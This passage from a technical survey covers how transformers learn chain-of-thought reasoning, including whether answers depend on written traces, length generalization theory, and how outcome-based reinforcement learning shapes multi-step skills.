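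The direct route was also easier in the arithmetic task. All the numbers were in the question, and a three-layer model could learn to combine them in one pass. There are only about 1.8 million possible questions, so 2 million random draws include roughly two-thirds of them. The test questions came from the same distribution. By contrast, Pengmei and colleagues' models had to answer questions about held-out entities, and models trained to answer directly never managed this for sorting. If simplicity bias works as Wang and colleagues propose, such tasks should favor using the written steps.

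The measures also differ. Pengmei and colleagues' gap measures whether traces and answers are correct together, and they did not edit the traces. They believe the mismatch early in training comes from a shortcut, but it could also come from models reading their own mistaken numbers. Once the gap closes, the models could be reasoning step by step or skipping steps. The curves therefore cannot contradict a finding about whether answers depend on the traces, and they do not establish that this dependence grew during training.

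### The experiment that would decide

Researchers could settle this by applying both measures to both tasks throughout training. They would train models on height comparisons and modular arithmetic, with errors in 0, 1, 10 or 30 percent of the traces but correct answers in all of them. At each checkpoint, they would calculate the gap from the model's own output and count an answer as correct only if it was entirely right.

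At the same checkpoints, they would edit one step so that the correct continuation changes. Bob's height would change from 72 to 60, making Chloe the tallest, and 18 would become 40. They would then count how often the model gives the answer implied by the edit, the original answer, or something else. Answers in the third category would indicate a mixed phase. Random edits would be less useful for heights because many wouldn't change who is tallest.

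The test should cover both familiar and held-out cases. In the arithmetic task, some pairs of numbers could appear in single multiplications but never in a full question. The test would also need several runs with different random seeds, because the phases varied so much.

When the early gap is at its peak, the model should still answer "Bob" after the edit if the gap comes from a shortcut, but switch to "Chloe" if it comes from faulty recall. If noise makes models abandon the steps, those trained on enough wrong heights should begin to ignore the edits late in training, while those trained on clean traces should continue to follow them. If the difficulty of the direct route matters, models should still follow the edits for held-out entities at noise levels where they have stopped following them for familiar ones.

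### Other models followed through training

No published study has run this experiment, but several have tracked related measures across checkpoints. Jin, Yang and Wang (*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, 2026) trained GPT-2 on questions that require following a chain of statements such as "every X is a Y" to one of two possible answers. They edited one statement so that the other answer became correct, then measured how often a model that had answered the original question correctly switched to the new answer. At the checkpoints with the best validation results, a model trained with written steps switched 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for a direct-answer model. Written steps evidently helped the model follow the statements. However, the edit changes the question and not the trace, so a skip-step model that followed the chain internally would also switch.

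Jin and colleagues mainly studied COCONUT, a method that gradually replaces written steps with vectors. Between the 11th and 20th passes through the data, accuracy rose from 72.8 to 90.6 percent, while the switching rate fell from 69.5 to 28.3 percent. The switching rate fell most when a vector replaced the third written step. When they postponed that replacement by six passes, the drop moved with it, which is good evidence that the replacement caused the drop.

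They also replaced all the vectors with random noise. Early in training, this changed 13.9 percent of the answers, but near the end it changed none, so the answers no longer depended on the vectors. On GSM8K problems with open-ended answers, the share of changed answers instead rose from 64 to 87 percent, while on a two-choice version of the same problems it fell from 32 to 10 percent. Dependence on intermediate steps can thus grow or shrink during training, and the form of the answer may affect which happens.

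*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on addition. The checkpoints were taken after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferred responses, and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Dalton blocked attention to individual parts of a trace and measured how much the later predictions changed. Statements about carried digits had more influence at the second and third checkpoints than at the first. But the second checkpoint did not show a comparable gain in accuracy, so a model can rely more on its written steps without getting better results.

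The experiment also shows that blocking a single line can easily miss a model's dependence on the written steps. Blocking the line where the third model applied a carry disturbed its answers little more than blocking a random line. Blocking both that line and the preceding one, where the model had calculated the carry, disturbed them more than blocking a random pair of lines. The model could apparently recover the carry from whichever line remained. Dalton also gave each checkpoint traces written by the others. All three did best with traces from the third, and their accuracy was similar when the traces came from the same source. This suggests that the later training improved the traces more than the model's ability to use them, though the checkpoints also differ in their training data.

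Something similar may happen when traces become more informative to a reader. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) followed two language models through 800 steps of reinforcement learning. They added hints to questions and had another model judge from the trace whether the hint had influenced the answer. These judgments improved most in the first 300 steps, then improved more slowly or got worse, depending on the training data. The improvement coincided with more attention to the question and, surprisingly, less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Attention is only an indirect sign of dependence, however. When Xiong and colleagues altered the traces' conclusions, the larger model's tendency to follow the change mostly rose and fell with its hint-test score, while the smaller model's results were mixed.

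*To Think or Not to Think* (2025) reports that as models learned which intermediate steps determine an answer, mistakes in those steps became more likely to make the answer wrong. This is consistent with the answer depending more on the steps over time, but the result comes from sorting the models' own errors, not from editing their traces.

### Longer training and reading a trace

Pengmei and colleagues suggest training for longer so that traces and answers align, while Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged training may encourage skipped steps. Which advice applies depends on the data. With clean traces, neither study found that longer training made models ignore their steps. When the steps contain frequent errors but the final answers are correct, longer training gives a model more time to learn to rely on the question instead of the steps. Such data can arise when developers collect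 model-written solutions and keep those with the right final answer. Real errors are not random replacements, though, so the noise threshold in the arithmetic task is weak evidence of how many errors a large model would tolerate.

Accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training. In the arithmetic task, accuracy rose from about 90 to 99 percent as the model stopped using the step, and in the COCONUT experiment it also rose as the model became less responsive to edits. In both cases, a developer who chose the most accurate checkpoint would have chosen one that ignored its intermediate steps. To detect this change, the developer would have to test at several checkpoints whether the answer depends on the steps.

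Reading the output also would not reveal whether the answer depends on the written steps. In the skip-step phase, 18 is still the most probable number for the model to write after 2 × 9 − 19, because 90 percent of the training steps are correct. If the model always wrote the most probable token, nearly every line would be correct, yet the answer 96 would not depend on the 18. A trace with errors may still have determined the answer, including the invalid traces of the maze models.

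Developers who want answers to depend on the trace may have to train for it. Jia and colleagues tried several ways of weakening the direct route from question to answer during reinforcement learning. One method stops the answer from attending to the question during weight updates. In models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, these methods generally increased measured dependence on the trace. The main measure is the share of the answer's gradient that falls on the trace. It estimates the effect of small changes to the trace, so it may not predict the effect of larger edits, such as changing 72 to 60.

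## Whether the learned procedure works beyond the trained length

A model that has learned the right rule for one step can apply it as many times as a problem requires, but one that has only fitted short traces may go wrong beyond the lengths it trained on. Researchers therefore test length generalization, meaning correct performance on problems that need more steps than any training example had.

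In earlier experiments, Nye and colleagues' scratchpad models could add somewhat longer numbers than those in training, but Puduppully and colleagues' model became less accurate on longer word problems. Such a drop could come from a slightly wrong rule or from a correct rule applied unreliably. Teacher forcing adds to the difficulty because a model that writes 100 steps on its own must build on 99 of its own results. To distinguish a wrong rule from unreliable application, theorists study tasks in which one step is a simple formula, so they can compare the learned rule with the correct one.

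### Gradient descent written out as a trace

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) study linear regression in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*. Each prompt contains n examples, each consisting of a list x of d numbers and a label y, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. The model has to work out the weights, which are the same throughout a prompt but differ between prompts.

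The trace is a series of estimates of the weights, starting from zero. Each comes from the one before by a step of gradient descent:

next w = w + (η/n) × Σ (y − w·x) x,

where the sum runs over the examples in the prompt and η is the step size. Here y − w·x is the current estimate's error on one example. This gradient descent takes place in the written trace and is separate from the gradient descent that trains the transformer.

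The transformer has one attention layer without softmax. If it has to answer at once, the best it can do is a single step of gradient descent. With the 10 weights and 20 examples used in the experiments, the researchers' formula gives a squared error 11/31, or 35 percent, as large as that of estimating zero. If the transformer writes a trace, the same layer can perform one step on each pass. According to the theorem, the error becomes very small after a number of steps proportional to log d, where d is the number of weights.

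They also prove that training finds these weights. The proof uses gradient flow, a continuous version of gradient descent. It assumes that training data is unlimited, that the irrelevant parts of the weight matrices start at zero, and that one parameter stays fixed. Early in training, the weights approach the correct values almost independently in each of d directions. The remaining errors are small in any one direction but large in total, and in a second stage they shrink together. In the experiments, models that started from random weights ended up with the same pattern.

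The guarantee covers runs with more steps than the training traces had. To prove this, Huang, Wang and Lee add up the errors the model makes at every step and show that the total stays small. It stays small because each step of the correct rule also shrinks the error left from earlier steps. In a direction where the examples have variance λ, a step multiplies that error by 1 − ηλ, so the error shrinks as long as λ is between 0 and 2/η. For the same reason, the model still works on prompts whose examples vary more or less than those in training, if the variances stay safely inside that range.

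### Finding the right line in a longer problem

In the regression task, the question stays the same size no matter how many steps the model takes. In many other tasks, a problem with more steps also has a longer question, so the model has to find the relevant part among more irrelevant text.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, studied this on a state-tracking task. A small example, with addition modulo 6, is

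b = a + 2, c = b + 5, a = 1.

To write the value of c in the trace "b = 3, c = 2", the model has to retrieve the instruction "c = b + 5" and the latest result, "b = 3", and combine them. The one-layer transformer has no position information. It finds the instruction by matching the name b, unlike the iteration heads of Cabannes and colleagues, which located the next input by subtracting positions. The feedforward network learns from one-step problems how to carry out an instruction. Attention then learns from two-step problems which two lines to retrieve.

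The length the model can handle depends on how sharply attention focuses on those two lines, which the researchers call attention concentration. Softmax gives every line some weight. Suppose each irrelevant line gets a thousandth of the combined weight of the two relevant ones. Ten irrelevant lines then take about 1 percent of the attention, but a thousand take half of it. The feedforward network doesn't have this problem because it performs the same operation on whatever attention outputs.

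In tasks like the addition example, exactly one instruction leads from any state to any other. For these tasks, Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that a model trained on one- and two-step problems generalizes to problems with up to about V^c steps, where V is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The theorem is about the accuracy of each step when the earlier steps are given correctly. If errors on individual steps are rare enough, complete traces are accurate too, as in Wies and colleagues' parity proof.

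The guarantee is much weaker when the instructions are permutations, which rearrange the possible states. Of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, 24 move the first object to the third place, so attending to the wrong instruction can still give the right next state. The training loss can therefore become very low before attention is sharply focused, and the theorem guarantees only that the model can handle problems twice as long as those in training. The paper describes this as a limit on how far the model generalizes, but the theorem does not prove that the model fails on longer problems.

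Their experiments show a large gap between the two kinds of task. They trained one-layer models with two attention heads on five-step problems and had them write complete traces without help. With addition modulo 6, accuracy was nearly perfect up to 160 steps. With permutations of five objects, it stayed high only up to a small multiple of five steps. Misleading instructions cannot fully explain the gap, because a randomly chosen instruction gives the right next state at a similar rate in both tasks, one time in five for the permutations and one in six for the additions. The proof suggests that the feedforward network also contributes, because with permutations it learns to respond unevenly to the instruction and the current state, which makes it harder for attention to keep the right balance between the two lines.

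Self-training can extend the length of problems the model solves. The model writes traces for problems twice as long as the ones it was trained on, trains on those traces, and repeats the process. In the proof, this works because the model already solves the longer problems almost perfectly, so its traces are reliable. Each round makes attention sharp enough for the next doubling. In the experiment, the training problems grew from 5 steps to 10, 20 and 40, after which the permutation model was nearly perfect on problems of 160 steps.

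The permutation result also extends the added-computation account. Composing permutations of five or more objects is one of the NC¹ tasks that a single pass probably cannot do at every length. Earlier theorems showed that weights for a step-by-step solution exist, but not that training could find them. Huang, Wen and colleagues show that gradient descent can find such weights, although they train the feedforward network and attention separately and allow only two blocks of the attention matrix to change.

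### A limited supply of training steps

Both groups assume unlimited training data. Takanami and Pehlevan return to the regression task and calculate what happens when the number of prompts and the length of the traces are limited and the examples contain some noise.

Their model predicts the next estimate from the current one, s, by the rule

next s = s + (1/n) × Σ (η y + x·(A s)) x.

The term with y pushes the estimate in the direction the labels indicate. The term with A should subtract what the current estimate already explains. If A is −η times the identity matrix, the rule is exactly gradient descent. Everything else in the rule is fixed, so the question is whether the traces determine A.

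A trace's first step is no help, because the estimate starts at zero and A times zero is zero whatever A is. With traces of K steps, each training prompt therefore provides K − 1 useful steps. If there are M training prompts and d weights to estimate, the training budget is

φ = τ(K − 1), where τ = M/d.

A second quantity, α = n/d, is the number of examples in each prompt divided by the number of weights. When α > 1, a prompt has enough examples to determine all the weights, and each useful step gives d equations about A. Since A has d² entries, the traces determine it once M(K − 1) > d, that is, once φ > 1.

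With 100 weights, α = 2 and τ = 0.6 mean 200 examples in each prompt and 60 training prompts. If the traces have two steps, φ is 0.6 and there are 60 useful steps, whose estimates span only 60 independent directions. In the other 40, the training objective's vanishingly small penalty on large weights sets A to zero, so the model keeps adding the contribution from the labels and never subtracts anything. With the step size of 0.15 and noise variance of 0.01 that Takanami and Pehlevan used, their formula gives an error after 100 steps roughly 50 times that of an estimate of zero.

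If the traces have three steps instead, φ is 1.2 and the 120 useful steps cover all 100 directions. The model reproduces gradient descent for any number of steps, even though no training trace had more than three. Its error eventually settles at about 0.01 times the error of an estimate of zero, and this remaining error is due to noise in the examples. Keeping two-step traces and doubling the number of prompts would have the same effect, since only the product M(K − 1) matters.

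Longer traces can substitute for more prompts here because each step adds a new direction. If later steps mostly repeated what earlier ones contained, they would contribute less than steps from new prompts. Takanami and Pehlevan conclude that the variety of states in the traces matters more than the number of steps.

Shorter prompts require a larger budget. When α is below 1, there are fewer examples than weights, and a step can move the estimate only in directions the examples contain. Each useful step then gives n equations instead of d, so the condition becomes φ > 1/α. Takanami and Pehlevan compare this to learning to sort from lists without repeated entries, which cannot show whether the rule should keep or remove duplicates.

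### Four kinds of long run

The error in a long run can behave in four ways. The table shows what happens with long prompts and with short ones, using α = 0.5 as the short example. The two boundaries below 1 come from solving Takanami and Pehlevan's equations at α = 0.5. The number of steps the model takes at test time is t.

| Examples per weight, α | Training budget, φ | Error in a long run |
|---|---|---|
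| Above 1 | Below 1 | Grows like t² |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | Same as gradient descent |
| 0.5 | Below about 0.46 | Grows like t² |
| 0.5 | About 0.46 to 0.55 | Grows exponentially |
| 0.5 | About 0.55 to 2 | Stays bounded |
| 0.5 | Above 2 | Same as gradient descent |

A transformer can match gradient descent and still not find the right weights. With 50 examples and 100 weights, even perfect gradient descent leaves a large error, because the prompt does not contain enough information to determine the weights.

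The model fits its training traces perfectly in every row of the table, so a developer cannot tell from a training loss of zero whether a model has learned a rule it can safely repeat.

### Errors that accumulate and errors that grow

Researchers call it overthinking when a model's answers get worse as it reasons for longer. Takanami and Pehlevan find two mechanisms for it.

A case with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the true weight is 1, the step size is 0.1, and the examples have an average squared value of 1. The rule becomes

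next s = s + a × s + 0.1,

and the correct value of a is −0.1. The table shows the estimate for this value and two wrong ones.

| Value of a | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.26 | 261 |

With a = 0, the model adds the same amount at every step and nothing cancels it. This error accumulation makes the estimate grow in proportion to the number of steps t, so the squared error grows like t². With a = 0.05, the model also multiplies its current estimate by 1.05 at each step. Each mistake then makes the next one larger, and this error amplification leads to exponential growth.

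All three rules agree after one step. After 10 steps, the rule with a = 0 happens to give the exact answer, while the correct rule is still well short of it. A test at 10 steps would have favored a rule that fails in longer runs.

With one weight, the second step of a trace would be enough to give the correct value of a, but with many weights, A can still be wrong in directions that the traces do not determine. Wrong values in those directions have no effect if the prompt never moves the estimate along them, so the error can stay bounded when prompts are short even though A is still wrong.

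### Why more step data can make long runs worse

With short prompts, increasing the budget changes the error's growth over a long run from quadratic to exponential before the error becomes bounded. For α = 0.5 and 100 weights, two-step traces from 40 prompts would put the model in the quadratic regime and traces from 50 prompts would put it in the exponential one, so the additional correct data would make long runs worse.

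When there is very little step data, the model hardly uses its current estimate and adds nearly the same amount at each step. With somewhat more data, it begins to use the estimate, but the short prompts do not yet determine how. In some directions, it adds to the estimate where it should subtract, and the error grows exponentially. Still more data corrects the sign, and the error becomes bounded. With long prompts, A is either correct or zero in each direction, so the model never feeds its estimate back with the wrong sign and the exponential growth does not occur.

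Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that this could explain a result in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), where a model's performance first fell and then recovered during fine-tuning on long traces. The match is loose because that result tracks one model during training, while the theory compares fully trained models that had different amounts of data.

### What the theory fixes in advance

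To make the calculation possible, Takanami and Pehlevan set every part of the attention layer except A by hand. They justify most of these choices by arguing that no direction in the data is special. They also rule out any update that does not depend on the prompt, and they show the model its latest estimate but not the earlier ones.

The theory also describes only the weights that minimize the training loss, so it cannot predict when a model would learn the correct rule or whether its long runs would get worse during training. Huang, Wang and Lee analyze the course of training, but only with unlimited data. Neither analysis covers a model partway through training on a limited set of traces.

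The results for short prompts are also less certain than those for long ones, because they rely on approximations for a very large number of weights and on an assumption about how the update's eigenvalues, which determine whether errors grow or shrink, change with the budget. The result that long prompts allow recovery above φ = 1 follows from counting independent directions in the traces, so it does not need that assumption.

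To check that the behavior does not depend on holding so much of the model fixed, Takanami and Pehlevan trained two models with more learned parameters. One had a single head of linear attention and learned its query, key and value matrices. The other had two heads of softmax attention and also learned the matrix that combines their outputs. They trained both models on two-step traces, with 32 weights to estimate from 24 examples (α = 0.75).

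With small budgets, the error in long runs stayed fairly low. With intermediate budgets, it rose quickly as the models took more steps, and with large budgets, it abruptly became stable. Within the range where it failed, the linear model also changed fairly sharply, which is consistent with errors first accumulating and then being amplified as the budget changed, while the softmax model changed gradually. This is probably because linear attention multiplies a small error by the same matrix at every step of a run, while in softmax attention the matrix depends on the current estimate.

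Their previous paper, *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026), similarly tested models that were trained without traces but ran for many steps at test time. The overall pattern again appeared with both linear and softmax attention. Where the error shrank with more steps, it fell almost exponentially in the linear model and more slowly in the softmax model.

These checks make it less likely that the pattern comes from learning only one matrix. But the models still had no feedforward network, and the researchers again blocked updates that ignored the prompt. The numerical boundaries apply only to the solvable model, so they can't be used to estimate how many traces a language model needs.

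### Learning a repeatable rule from its first step

One result shows that a single step can sometimes be enough. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction* (Wu and Cao, 2026) studies a model that classifies a new point by a majority vote among the K labeled points nearest to it. For odd K of 3 or more and at least K + 2 labeled points, a one-layer transformer cannot do this reliably in one pass, but it can if it finds one neighbor at a time.

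On each pass, attention selects the nearest point that the model has not yet used. The model adds that point's label to a running total and records its position. It subtracts 2 from the similarity score of each recorded point, which puts that point below every unused one because similarity ranges from −1 to 1. For example, if three points have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and −0.2, the model selects the first. That point's score then drops to −1.1, so the model selects the second point next and then the third.

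Training covers only the first selection, when there is no earlier neighbor to exclude. The model still learns to exclude points because the new point is perfectly similar to itself and its position is already in the record. To select a neighbor, the model has to penalize that position. At later steps, the same penalty applies to every neighbor the model has added. The proof shows that gradient descent makes attention increasingly sharp and brings the penalty to exactly the required size relative to similarity.

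In experiments with 20 labeled points, the trained model reached nearly perfect accuracy with one, three and five neighbors. Models trained to give the three- or five-neighbor answer directly did much worse. The test used only cases with clearly different distances. The training target also specifies how to record the selected neighbor, so the model does not have to invent a way to record it.

In the regression task, training on one step could not have taught the model the rule, however many prompts it saw, because the estimate starts at zero and the first step never requires the model to correct it. In neighbor selection, by contrast, the first step already requires the model to exclude a point, which is the operation that makes the later steps work.

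## Whether correct steps must be supplied

Most of the models so far learned from traces that a person, a program or another model had written. Even when Kim and Suzuki trained without teacher forcing, they compared every step with the correct one. Training with an outcome reward removes that help, because it scores only the final answer. If such training can produce useful steps, models can learn the skill without being given correct ones. One reason to doubt that it can is that GPT-2 did not learn to use vectors in place of written steps when trained on final answers alone. DeepSeek-R1 did improve with an outcome reward, but its base model had already trained on a vast amount of text, probably including many worked solutions.

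### Following a chain with only the answer to go by

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, removed that complication with a small artificial task. Each prompt describes two separate chains, such as

7 → 2 → 5 → 1 and 3 → 8 → 4 → 6,

but lists their links in an arbitrary order, followed by a starting point. If the start is 7, the answer is 1, the end of its chain. The model may write other points first, and it stops when it writes either endpoint. The reward is 1 for the right endpoint and 0 for the wrong one.

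A model that answers at once cannot do this reliably for long chains. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove this by showing that any solution would also solve the permutation problem from the added-computation account, which a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve in one pass unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. Any fixed number of written steps does not help. If the number of steps can grow, one layer is enough, because the model can follow one link at a time, as in the chain of lookups.

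This direct route earns no extra reward. A model that mostly steps backward, sometimes steps forward and rarely changes chains will also reach the right endpoint, though its walk may be any length. The theorem therefore has to show which method training finds. It analyzes policy gradient, which changes the weights to increase the average reward of the model's own outputs.

The proof covers a one-layer transformer without softmax, in which only the attention matrix changes and no point starts out special. Three numbers then control every step: how strongly the model attends to the link that leaves the current point, to the link that arrives there, and to all the others. Sometimes the model makes a long jump, a move that changes its distance from the end by two or more. After a long jump, it is equally likely to finish at either endpoint, so

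P(correct) = (1 − h) × S + h/2,

where h is the probability of at least one long jump and S is the probability of finishing correctly without one. Only runs without a long jump can do better than chance.

Suppose, to simplify, that a model steps forward 80 percent of the time and otherwise makes a long jump, after which its answer is right half the time. When it starts one step from the end, it is right 90 percent of the time, and raising the 80 percent to 81 adds half a percentage point. When it starts fifty steps from the end, it almost always jumps somewhere along the way, so it is right only 50.0007 percent of the time, and the same improvement adds about 0.0006 percentage points. Training only on hard problems therefore gives policy gradient almost no signal.

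According to the theorems, if a share c of the training problems start within some fixed distance of the end, then after a training time proportional to n²/(cε²), where n is the chain length, every step is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds however far from the end a problem starts, because the same three numbers control every step. If all the training problems start at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behavior barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

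The positive result also requires a model that already steps forward slightly more often than backward. The proof works only if every training problem is either easy or very hard, though Ran-Milo and colleagues suspect a better proof could drop this condition.

The experiments trained all the weights from tiny random values, with starting points spread evenly along the chain. The table shows how often the model got the right answer and how often it did so by going straight along the chain.

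| Points in each chain | Correct answers | Solved by direct traversal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 94.2% |

On chains of 12, a model trained only on starting points within four steps of the end solved every test problem by direct traversal, including those that needed 11 steps. It did better than the model trained on the full range of starting points.

So rewarding a model for its answer can produce a correct step-by-step procedure without any demonstrations. But random attempts earn a reward more often on this task than on most mathematics problems, because it has only two possible endings and a model that moves at random reaches the right one about half the time.

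### Easy problems for language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested two ordinary language models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on shuffled equations such as "x₃ = x₄ + 1", using arithmetic modulo 2. The hardest problems required a chain of 14 dependent calculations. The reward depended on the final answer and the output format. The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems after training on each of three problem sets.

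| Depth of the training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Every answer is 0 or 1, so the models trained only on the hardest problems scored close to chance. The number of difficulty levels does not explain the difference, since Qwen reached 96.8 percent with three widely spaced levels but only 52.9 percent with the three hardest. Training only on very easy problems was not enough either.

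The developers had already trained these models to follow instructions, and the prompt asked them to show their reasoning, so the models did not have to discover writing steps on their own. The experiment shows that a reward can lead a model to a reliable procedure when the model can already write something like one.

A large gap in difficulty can also stall progress. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, for another multi-step task, that a transformer that has mastered one level starts to succeed at the next if difficulty rises smoothly. If the gaps are large, its accuracy stays flat for a long time and then jumps, as in grokking.

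### A few demonstrations and a reward

Developers can also combine the two methods by supplying a few correct traces and then training with a reward. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using the parity of all the bits in a 50-bit input. In a fraction p of the training sequences (25 percent in the main experiment), the response contained the running parity, one token per bit. The remaining responses contained only the answer.

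The transformer learned the long responses quickly but made no progress on the short ones, which required it to learn parity from answers alone, a task gradient descent struggles with. Its sampled responses matched the training mixture. A quarter were long and correct, and the rest were short guesses that were right half the time. With p as the share of long responses, overall accuracy was therefore (1 + p)/2, or 62.5 percent. With greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token, accuracy stayed at 50 percent even after about 10 million training sequences.

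Greedy decoding fails because of a choice at the second token. A long response has probability p and begins with the first input bit. A short response is a guess that matches that bit half the time, so a matching short response has probability (1 − p)/2. After writing a token equal to the first bit, the model continues only if p is larger than (1 − p)/2, which requires p to exceed one-third. When p is 25 percent, a matching short response has probability 37.5 percent, so the model stops. The trained transformers changed from failure to success at about the same threshold.

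A reward shifts this balance. In the simplest version, the model samples responses, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. All the long responses survive but only half the short ones, so the share of long responses becomes

2p / (1 + p).

Each round of training doubles the odds of a long response. If 25 percent of responses are long at the start, one round raises the share to 40 percent, which is enough for greedy decoding to succeed. Starting from 5 percent, the share rises to about 10, 17, 30 and then 46 percent, so four rounds are enough. The model's responses get longer because long ones are right more often, even though length itself is not rewarded.

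In the experiments, several reinforcement learning methods quickly raised greedy accuracy from 50 to 100 percent, while the typical response grew from 1 token to 50. A reward for the final answer was usually enough, but switching to reinforcement learning too early could make a model write long, incorrect responses. The theorem covers only a series of linear predictors similar to Malach's, with a reward that checks every written step as well as the answer. It also allows the share of long demonstrations to shrink polynomially with the number of bits d (for example, as 1/d²) but not exponentially (as 1/2^d), because the model must first see enough of them to learn how to write one.

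Tsilivis and colleagues found the same pattern in five-digit multiplication, where accuracy rose from near zero to 100 percent after the switch to reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with traces in only 5 percent of the examples. With reinforcement learning, it soon matched and then exceeded the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on all the traces. By the end, its solutions no longer resembled those in the fine-tuning data, which the researchers attribute to the model's earlier training on other text.

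In the parity experiments, someone still had to supply correct traces, and the reward only made a small number go further.

### What each route needs

CoT supervision requires correct traces, but the model doesn't have to be able to solve the problem already. Training with an outcome reward requires only a way to check answers, but the model must generate rewarded traces often enough to learn from them.

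How often a model must already succeed to learn from a reward depends on the number of attempts it gets at each problem. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, 57 percent of groups of eight will contain at least one success. At 0.1 percent, fewer than 1 percent of groups will. Success is even rarer on long problems. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) considers a model that has some chance of completing a short block of steps correctly. If that chance is 10 percent and a problem has 10 such blocks, the model completes the whole trace correctly once in 10 billion attempts. The paper calls training directly on full-length problems with a reward "hopeless" and builds up from short blocks instead.

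Easy problems and rare demonstrations both give the model a reasonable chance of an early reward. Once it has that chance, the lack of supervised steps may matter less. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that in some settings, learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from intermediate steps, up to a factor polynomial in the sequence length. That factor could still be large for long traces.

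A reward also gives weaker control over what the model learns, since it pays equally for every way of reaching the right answer.

### The case that rewards amplify existing skills

If a model must already succeed occasionally, a reward may only make it do more often what it could do before. The usual test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, pass@k is

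1 − (1 − q)^k.

According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning often raised accuracy when models had few attempts at each problem, but that the base model caught up or did better when they had many. This suggests that the base model could already produce the solutions.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But a single sampled attempt already succeeded 23.5 percent of the time, so the problems were not far beyond its reach.

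Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how many token choices must come from a model trained with reinforcement learning to reproduce its advantage over the base model. On 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then generated answers with the base model, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. The two differed at about 4 percent of positions, and substituting those tokens recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", with no other change, recovered 35 percent.

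The base model can evidently carry out most of a solution once it has the right decisions, but training still contributes those decisions. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own first choice at the same positions, after the same opening word, accuracy reached only 14.7 percent, compared with 18.4 percent with the trained model's choices. Power sampling, which makes the base model's likely responses even more likely, did no better than greedy decoding on these problems. The reward therefore did more than strengthen the model's existing preferences.

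### The case that rewards create new ones

The strongest evidence for new skills comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), which trained a transformer from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". The model first practiced single rewrites. It then had to reduce a long string to one target letter, and was rewarded for reaching that letter and using a valid format. On the harder problems, solving by single rewrites took more than the 256 tokens allowed.

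On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. A program that checked every rewrite showed that the model first became better at single rewrites, then began to combine them, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". It discovered such shortcuts throughout training and increasingly reused them.

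A control that imitated only the model's successful attempts improved faster at first but then stalled, because it also copied any invalid shortcuts they contained. GRPO can discourage such shortcuts by comparing successes with failures. If an invalid rewrite appears in two of four successful attempts but in three of four failed ones, GRPO makes it less likely, while imitation makes it more likely.

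Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. In seven of nine circuits, the model correctly applied a kind of shortcut that training had never required. But these problems were unsolvable partly because of the token limit. The base models already knew the individual operations and might have solved more of the problems with a higher limit. The new skill was a shorter way to combine operations learned in earlier training.

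Those parts have to include some practice in chaining. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of shortening rewrites in the earlier training the same but made them follow one another less often, the shortcuts largely failed to emerge. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) reports that a model trained only on two separate operations scored zero on their combination, and that GRPO did not raise that score.

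By contrast, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that a language model that knew separate string functions could learn to combine them through reinforcement learning, and could then handle longer combinations than it had practiced. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning worked only when the training included problems that required combining functions. The model began with broad language training, so it may already have known something about combining operations.

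### Why both sides can be right

Part of the disagreement depends on whether "skill" means a single step or a complete solution. If a model gets each of 10 steps right half the time, it completes all of them about once in 1,000 attempts. If training with a reward raises its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, it completes them about 35 percent of the time. The model has only improved at steps it could already do, but a test with 100 attempts would usually show that a previously unsolved problem is now solved. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues on this basis that such solutions should count as new abilities.

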